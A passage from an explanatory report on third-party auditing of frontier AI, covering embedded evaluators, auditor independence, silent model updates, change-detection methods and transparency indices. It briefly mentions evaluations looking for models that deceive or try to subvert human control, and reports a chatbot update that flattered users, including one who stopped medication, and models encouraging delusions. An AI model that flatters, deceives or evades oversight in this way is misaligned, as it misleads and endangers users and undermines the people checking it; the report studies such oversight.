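Under the EU rule for high-risk systems, the provider is usually the first to judge whether a change is substantial. Living assessments would improve on this because the auditors would define a material change beforehand and their software would look for it. But extensive monitoring belongs to AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult at best when they wrote. An AAL-2 audit includes only limited monitoring, such as a check that the model under examination is the one in use.

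### Auditors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is inadequate. A model may do serious damage during internal use, well before release. The risk also depends on procedures, such as how staff respond to a warning, that nobody can observe by questioning the model. Apollo, which specialises in testing models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

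In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic has supplied the six team members with equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

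A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Each assessor has an agreed area to examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for signs that models are trying to subvert human control during training, testing or internal use at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

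| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, with a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months from Apollo, and a six-week pilot with Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | On site, within an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes its results and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
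| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can disclose that it did so | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can explain the limits of its work |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. The assessors' right to explain limits on their access is still worth having, because if OpenAI refused Apollo access to an important test, readers could at least learn of the gap.

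METR's first report from its new position, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR described the missing evidence where it could, and listed what it could and could not discuss.

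The outcome had been different in the spring, when METR studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, apart from items noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports cover different subjects, and the speed of a company's research is an obvious trade secret, so they do not establish a trend. Still, the comparison suggests that deeper access can leave the public with less of the evidence, because auditors see more that a company wants to hide from competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

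A White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 should lead to more audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also agreed to adopt minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027, and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Unlike the audit duties in Illinois and New York City law, these pledges are voluntary. They also set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later.

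### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit is of limited use if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for evidence of what companies did after outsiders reported problems. It draws on 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, taken from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

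Most findings did not call for a response, so the researchers narrowed the list. They classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a specific, proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

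The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also documented effects on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures what companies documented, and it probably overstates how often they did nothing. A developer that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider, would count as not having responded. The figure is still a poor sign for transparency, because outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from neglect. It is weaker evidence about embedded auditors, who can ask staff what happened to an earlier recommendation. The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, drawing on oversight in fields such as food, transport and finance.

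### Payment and independence

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, and failed to stop one of the best-known accounting frauds. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better.

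Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's payment must never depend on the result, but accept that this rule is not enough, since an auditor can still worry about losing the next contract. Insurers could pay instead, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options because there is little evidence on how well they work. They also have an interest in the question, since several work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work from greater demand for audits.

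Auditors can depend on the companies they audit for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that it has no authority Anthropic could not revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Brundage and colleagues would require public registers of such conflicts, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. These measures would help with these ties, but an auditor whose access depends on the company's goodwill could still lose that access by annoying it.

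Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Julie Andersen Hill, an expert in banking law, rejects the comparison, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers, while these evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill thinks evaluators whom a company selects, restricts and may ignore look much like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, concedes evaluators have no veto but says they can force a company to make an informed decision before release.

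Unlike a compliance department, METR is free to publish, and a company may fear a critical report. But publication works only if customers, investors or lawmakers act on it, and the Belfer results give little reason to rely on embarrassment alone. Hill acknowledges that bank supervisors have missed major failures and grown too close to the banks, so legal authority would not remove the risk of capture.

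### Expertise and box-ticking

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo between 15 and 20. Many of the people best qualified to audit AI companies have worked for them or own shares in them, so strict independence rules would shrink the pool further. Brundage and colleagues suggest barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other specialists contribute if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest training academic researchers and letting large accounting firms subcontract technical work.

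These measures are sensible for AAL-1, but they will take time to produce enough auditors for the higher levels, where audits need teams for years. Access does not solve the problem either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, told reporters that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. If six companies need auditors by the same deadline, some may well hire firms that know more about auditing than about AI.

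Inexperienced auditors are also more likely to rely on checklists. Companies can then prepare for the list and neglect whatever is missing from it, a recurring complaint about financial audits. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also recommend trying to break the safeguards, as security testers do with computer networks.

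A deeper weakness is that auditors have few demanding standards to audit against. Laws mostly require frontier developers to have some kind of safety policy, so an auditor may confirm only that a company has followed a policy that was too weak. Certification of a management system has a similar problem. Auditors can also criticise the policy itself, and Brundage and colleagues want them to do so by comparing it with good practice across the industry, but a company that disagrees can keep its policy.

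### Trusting the auditor

If a company removes the decisive evidence, the reader has to trust the auditor instead of the company. That may be an improvement, because an auditor with no shares in the company has less reason to mislead, and one that works for several companies has a reputation to protect. That reputation depends partly on keeping secrets, since a company will not open its files to an organisation that leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to material that only selected staff may see.

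Secrecy nevertheless makes the auditor's mistakes harder to find. Readers of the November report can see METR's conclusions but must trust it for most of the reasons. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers cannot examine that evidence to check whether they would interpret it differently. Brundage and colleagues propose that a second auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. They also want an oversight body that inspects auditors' unredacted work and can withdraw their accreditation, as a US board does for the accountants of listed companies. With either arrangement, the public would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

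## Whether release documents still describe the systems in use

An audit finding, system card or certificate for version 3 of a chatbot helps customers only if they can tell that they are using version 3. On the certificate view, changes to a system matter little if each document names a fixed version and readers can find out which version they have. Supporters of the continuing view reply that this condition is often not met, because most people use AI models that run on someone else's computers, and the provider can change the system without changing its name.

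The dispute involves two problems that can occur independently. Outsiders may be unable to match a document to the system in use, and the system's behaviour may have changed enough to make the document wrong. If a provider published no version numbers but never changed its model, outsiders could not confirm that the system card described the model in use, even though every figure in it might still be correct.

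### What can change behind a model's name

Most businesses reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Suppose a lender's customer-service chatbot sends a borrower's question to a provider. A router may first choose which model answers, for instance a small one for an easy question. The provider may add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the borrower never sees, and retrieval software may add passages from a collection of documents. The model then uses its weights to write an answer. Safety classifiers, separate models that look for harmful content, may block the question or the answer.

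The provider can change any of these parts after release. It can also store the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but rounds every weight, for example from 0.347 to 0.3. Rounding one weight has a tiny effect, but rounding billions of them can change some of the model's answers.

The same model may therefore behave differently depending on which company runs it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it runs OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI's own API lacks this filter. It also found that Together AI disclosed the precision at which it ran one of OpenAI's openly released models, while Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same weights.

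They define a silent update as a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly link to a named version and date. The weights need not change, so an unannounced tightening of a safety filter would count. A new model would not count if the release notes gave its name and date.

The model name in a customer's software may be an alias or a snapshot. An alias, such as "gpt-5", is a label that the provider can point to a newer model at any time. A snapshot, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", refers to a fixed version. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and its release notes recorded ten releases under that name over nineteen months. A business that tested "deepseek-chat" at the start and never changed its code would have ended up using a very different model. By Abraham and Bucknall's definition, these updates were not silent, because DeepSeek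 documented them. But if an audit report gave only the alias, a later reader could not tell from it which model the auditor had tested.

A customer can avoid this problem by choosing a snapshot, but only until the provider retires it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) reviewed providers' documents and found notice periods of zero to six months. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider did not give the notice it had promised.

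### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall built a scorecard to measure how well outsiders can follow such changes. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that run models from several developers. The 29 questions for the nine companies cover version names, change logs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, links between safety tests and versions, repeatable results, and support for outside monitoring. The hosts have four separate questions.

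One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores and whether the scorer had treated similar cases alike. This is weaker than having two people score independently. Whenever every provider scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched for a counterexample.

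The nine providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, though Meta was harder to assess because its API was open only to a preview group or waiting list for part of the study. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
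| Keeps public release notes or a change log | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can choose | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Points out safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the snapshot that it evaluated | 1 of 9 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
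| Lets an outsider link an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| States which snapshot runs its consumer chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish results, but they rarely publish the information that would connect those results to a system in use. Abraham and Bucknall call this connection a chain of custody, by analogy with the records used in court to show that the blood sample in the laboratory is the one the police collected. They did not find a complete chain at any provider.

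Anthropic came closest to documenting the system its customers used. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 stated that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers could request by name. But some figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Those figures may be more useful for estimating the worst case, but they do not describe the product that customers received.

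The score of zero for linking responses to evaluations depends partly on how much proof is required. A customer who trusts Anthropic's labels could match Claude Opus 4.7 to its card fairly well, but has no way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the API are the ones Anthropic tested. Abraham and Bucknall required that confirmation, which is reasonable for a regulator but perhaps more than most businesses need. They also stress that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence and does not imply misconduct. They consulted many of the documents in May 2026, before the companies released their current models.

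### Matching GPT-5 to its system card

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is one of the best-documented models in the sample. An auditor might want to know whether the safety scores in its forty-page system card apply to the model her client uses.

The card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but her client's software requests "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not identify which dated snapshot produced the scores. The snapshot's date fits the release, so she could reasonably guess that it was the one tested. Even if she was right, she could not confirm that the safety classifiers and system prompt were the same as in OpenAI's tests. She also could not tell which revision of the content policy had applied to the tested model, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service.

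OpenAI could have fixed the first problem by naming the snapshot in the card. The others are harder to fix because they involve parts of the system that have no public version number.

OpenAI's older API also returns a code called a system fingerprint, which OpenAI says identifies the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether the code works as an identifier. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names, using the same prompt, account and settings throughout. The steadiest snapshot returned 37 different codes and another returned 163. No code accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses from any model, so an auditor who recorded one code would often see a different one a minute later. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of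 its newer API.

These results rule out the fingerprint as a way of identifying a system, but they don't show that the models' behaviour changed. OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers, and two machines that give practically the same answers might have different fingerprints.

### Contracts that restrict testing

An auditor who cannot match the documents to the system in use could run her own tests, if the provider's terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall judged that only three of the nine providers permit benchmarking by outsiders. Cohere is the clearest example of a provider that does not, since its terms forbid use of the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Cohere also has the highest percentage on the scorecard, slightly ahead of OpenAI, because two questions about consumer chatbots did not apply to it. A company can evidently publish a lot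 about its models and still restrict outsiders who want to test them.

The other five restrictions are less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think a provider could plausibly apply these clauses to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. Because the two companies compete directly, this is weak evidence that a university researcher would lose access. Still, a researcher depends on the provider's goodwill, and Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Conditions could include publishing the method, having no commercial purpose and notifying the provider.

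### What a content hash can prove

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already uses a better identifier. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a digital fingerprint that software computes from the deployment's files. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash with her results, and a customer can request the same version a year later.

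A hash is a much stronger identifier than a name, since a company cannot point the same hash to different files. Abraham and Bucknall treat the method as proof that fixed identifiers are practical in a working service. They acknowledge that it does not answer every question about a closed system, and it has at least two limits.

A hash covers only the files that went into it. If a bank adds its own system prompt and content filter to a model from Replicate, the model's hash stays the same when the bank rewrites the prompt or removes the filter. The evaluator's results could then be wrong for the bank's chatbot even though the model hasn't changed. The bank could hash its prompt and filter as well, but someone would have to do this for every part that affects the answers.

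The other limit is that customers see an answer and a hash, but cannot check that the answer came from the files that were hashed. Even someone who has the files and can compute the hash herself must trust the host to have used those files for her request.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest closing this gap with cryptographic attestation. The provider runs the model in a protected area of a processor, and the hardware records the weights and configuration when the model starts. It then signs each answer with a key tied to that record. If the provider later changed a filter within the recorded configuration, the record would no longer match. An auditor could check this without seeing the weights. However, the method requires the provider's cooperation and expensive engineering, and it fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. It would also prove only that the system in use is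 the one that was tested, not that the tests were adequate.

### Evidence that behaviour has changed

Missing links matter more because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. In an early test, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. According to Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, they found large changes on several tasks, including mathematics, code and sensitive questions. But Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. It is therefore good evidence that a model family can change a lot in three months, but it did not test whether a fixed snapshot changes.

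The best-known case since then is the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025. According to a CNN report cited in an article published by the OECD, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication, and the model replied that it was proud of them. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it the week before could not tell whether their results still applied.

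Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, measured a similar change in the model behind the alias "gpt-5-chat-latest". They used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and a second model played the user for 20 turns. In August 2025 the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The August results came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in procedure might explain part of the gap. But GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two runs, which makes that explanation less likely.

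The change was large and apparently for the better, and a safety document from August would have been badly out of date. Customers can tell from the word "latest" in the name that the model may change, so the case is better evidence about aliases than about snapshots. Kirgis and colleagues also found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. Tests of the API can therefore misdescribe the chatbot even on the day of the test.

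Facchini's study covers a longer period. Models from several providers decided whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while only the founder's name and university varied. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini used. The fourth had kept its identifier and still favoured founders from elite universities, but its investment premium for them had fallen to about four-fifths of its original size.

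All 16 runs, across models and dates, showed the same preference for elite universities. An old audit was therefore a good guide to whether the models were biased but a poor guide to the size of the bias. This partly supports the certificate view, at least for faults that many models share. A year-old report would have been enough for a buyer who wanted to avoid models with this bias, but not for one who needed to correct for its exact size.

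A model's behaviour can also change under an identifier that the provider promises to keep fixed. Anthropic's documentation states that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model under one of these identifiers. One component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of repeated runs in June, but in all runs when the researchers later tried to recreate those conditions. They attribute the difference to the serving layer, the software that runs the model, which customers cannot keep at a fixed version.

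Systems sometimes change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A rule requiring providers to announce every deliberate update would not have covered these changes, because Anthropic did not intend them.

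### Detecting changes from outside

These cases show that some deployed systems change materially, but researchers chose many of the cases because something had gone wrong. Continuous monitoring gives a better idea of how often systems change. Until recently it was too expensive because it required asking each model hundreds of questions every day.

In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. They averaged each token's values separately for two periods, then took the mean of the absolute differences between the periods. If one token's average went from −0.5 to −0.9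 and another's from −1.2 to −1.8, the result would be (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5.

The values vary a little even when nobody changes the model, for example because the server is handling other requests at the same time. Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The invented figure of 0.5 would have been too small. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per model at the prices of the time.

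Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months in total. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because their weights are public. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

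No changes were detected at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. One of these was the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", which returned 129 different system fingerprints when Ristea and Mavroudis tested it the following spring. The two results cover different periods, but they suggest that a provider's infrastructure can vary constantly without much visible effect on the model's output, and that a new fingerprint does not necessarily indicate a silent update.

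Many APIs do not report log probabilities, so the same research group developed a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and the model then gives only one of the two tokens.

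The researchers sent five such prompts three times each. If a tie is perfectly even, an unchanged model will still give three identical answers a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). Identical answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence of a change, but the chance that an unchanged model would give them for all five is about one in a thousand (0.25⁵). Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. A public change log confirmed one of these changes, showing that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

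Other tests compare longer samples of text. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a statistical test that can detect a new model or some hidden instructions, and suggests that developers share the cost through community observatories. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers hosts that may secretly substitute a cheaper version of an open-weight model. It warns that a dishonest host could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

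All these methods detect changes, but most cannot show whether a change matters. In the log-probability study, one suspected change was probably a superficial difference in how the system turned tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. The count of 37 therefore does not show how many release documents had become wrong.

To judge whether a change in a system matters, testers have to measure behaviour that people care about and allow for chance. Kaplan gives the example of a model whose rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each test has 1,000 questions, that is a rise from four harmful answers to nine, which could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 40 to 90 in tests of 10,000 questions almost certainly reflects a real difference. Kaplan recommends first testing the same model twice to see how much the results differ when nothing has changed.

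*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure for comparing versions, the share of requests that receive a different type of outcome:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are what the old and new versions do with request x, such as answering or refusing. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, the new version answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The overall refusal rate falls by only one percentage point, but D is 5% because it counts changes in both directions. However, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version's results differed between runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, so a D of 5% might be noise. D also misses a change from a good answer to a bad one, because both count as answers.

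A model's behaviour can also depend on its settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, up to three-quarters of it harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's behaviour was indistinguishable from that of a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it became steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. A company that repeated its safety tests after an update, but only with reasoning on, could miss a problem that appears when customers switch reasoning off to save money.

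### Deciding which changes need disclosure

Providers change their systems so often that announcing every change would overload users with trivial information and bury the important notices. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) make this argument in *Update Opacity*, but they argue that silence is no better, because people learn when to trust a system and may not notice when what they learned no longer holds. A doctor who has learned that a tool rarely misses fractures may rely on it too much after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosing a change only when it crosses a threshold that matters to a particular group of users.

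Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague legal terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each leading to a different duty. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and the figures in the last column here are invented.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full | Refusals of dangerous requests fall by six points, and the limit is three |
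| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit | Update the documentation | 9% of answers change type, and the limit is 5% above normal variation of 3% |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Disclose the change in a log within a fixed time | A new safety filter starts on Monday, and the provider has seven days to log it |

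The component trigger would fill the largest gap, because existing rules mostly concern the model, while users deal with the whole system. It would also give customers a likely explanation when their own tests show a difference. But it is the trigger most likely to cause the overload that Ferrario and Hatherley describe, since a provider might reword a system prompt several times a week. Providers could reduce this overload by keeping a searchable log and sending alerts only for the capability and drift triggers.

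Providers would probably object to the cost and the loss of flexibility. A more serious problem is that they could optimise for the test set. If a provider knows which 1,000 prompts decide whether it must re-evaluate a model, it can keep the model's answers to those prompts almost unchanged while behaviour elsewhere changes a great deal. This can happen without fraud, because engineers who run the official test before every release will naturally give priority to fixing the problems it detects.

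Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a private set, but accept that neither would fully solve the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using public and private prompts together. Anyone could repeat the public test, and if the public results stayed steady while the private ones changed, that would suggest the provider had adapted to the public test. The private prompts would have to look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and places, or the provider could identify them too.

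The component trigger needs no test set, but like the hospital's log, it relies on an organisation to record its own changes. If several outside monitors detect a shift on 12 March and the provider's log has no entry for that week, a regulator or an auditor with inside access has a specific date to ask about.

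## How transparency is scored and what the scores show

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard covers only disclosure about versions and changes. Other researchers have scored how much AI companies disclose across a much wider range of topics, from their training data to the effects of their products. The best-known result is that companies averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed both the questions and the list of companies in between, so the comparison means little without some knowledge of how they calculated each average.

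### How researchers build a score

Researchers who score transparency start by choosing indicators, which are specific questions such as whether a developer states the size of its training data. They decide what evidence earns a point, choose the companies, and collect what each one has disclosed. After scoring the evidence, they usually let the companies correct mistakes or disclose more, and then add up the points.

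Suppose researchers score two vendors of credit-scoring models on five indicators, each worth one point.

| Indicator | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor B under a stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the sources of its training data | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States how much computing power it used | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes the results of its risk tests | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Reports serious incidents after release | 0 | 1 | 1 |
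| Publishes a policy on acceptable uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 (60%) | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |

Both vendors score 60%, but a credit bureau that wants to know whether a vendor used its files can find out only from vendor A. A lender worried about wrongful refusals would learn much more from vendor B.

The last column shows the scores if, a year later, the researchers also require vendors to publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the risk tests. Vendor B loses a third of its points even though its disclosures haven't changed.

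### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The figures of 58 and 41 come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities launched in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model that companies adapt for many products. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, in three groups. "Upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, including data, labour and computing power. "Model" indicators cover its properties, tests and release. "Downstream" indicators cover how people use it, the rules for using it and its effects on society.

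| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 are unchanged |
| Who compiled the evidence | The researchers | The developers | Seven developers, and the researchers for the other six |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 12 and 54 | 33 and 85 | 14 and 95 |

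*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scored developers on information they had already made public. On average, they earned 17% of the points for computing power and 11% for impact. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. The average overall score rose by 21 points in about six months.

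Much of that rise came from the reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), a later version of the same study, their new disclosures added 14.2 points to the average. The gain in transparency was real, since the researchers published the reports, but it depended on developers agreeing to take part. It was also uneven, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

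*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) keeps nine of the earlier indicators, adds 55 new ones, and derives the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. Some indicators are now stricter. For example, developers could previously earn a point with a very general description of what a model can do, but now they have to list the capabilities they specifically trained it for.

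Other changes made points easier to earn. Developers need to name only the five largest sources of each kind of data. They can also earn a point without supplying the information if they explain that another company holds it and name that company. For instance, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used.

Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed in 89.4% of cases. They settled the rest by discussion and sent the results to the companies. The companies' replies raised the average score by almost ten points, so a company's willingness to respond noticeably affects its score.

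Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024. One company that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to facts that only the companies could supply, such as an organisation chart. But the companies that did not write reports may also be more secretive. On six indicators for which any disclosure would already be public, they averaged 3.5 points, against 4.6 for the others. This smaller gap suggests that both explanations are partly right.

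### How much of the fall in 2025 was real

The average score fell about 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, from 57.9 to 40.7. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell much less, from 55.3 to 49.2. The rest of the drop came from changes in which companies were scored. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, and removing them lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and adding them lowered it by another 8.5 points.

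Even the six-point fall is an imperfect measure of what the nine companies did, because the indicators differed between the two years. Two of the companies, Anthropic and Mistral, had also stopped writing their own reports. The average also combines large rises and falls. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18, and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

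A like-for-like comparison would use only these nine companies and the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues examine the companies' answers on this basis but do not calculate an average. They do give examples of companies that disclosed less about their new model than they had about the old one:

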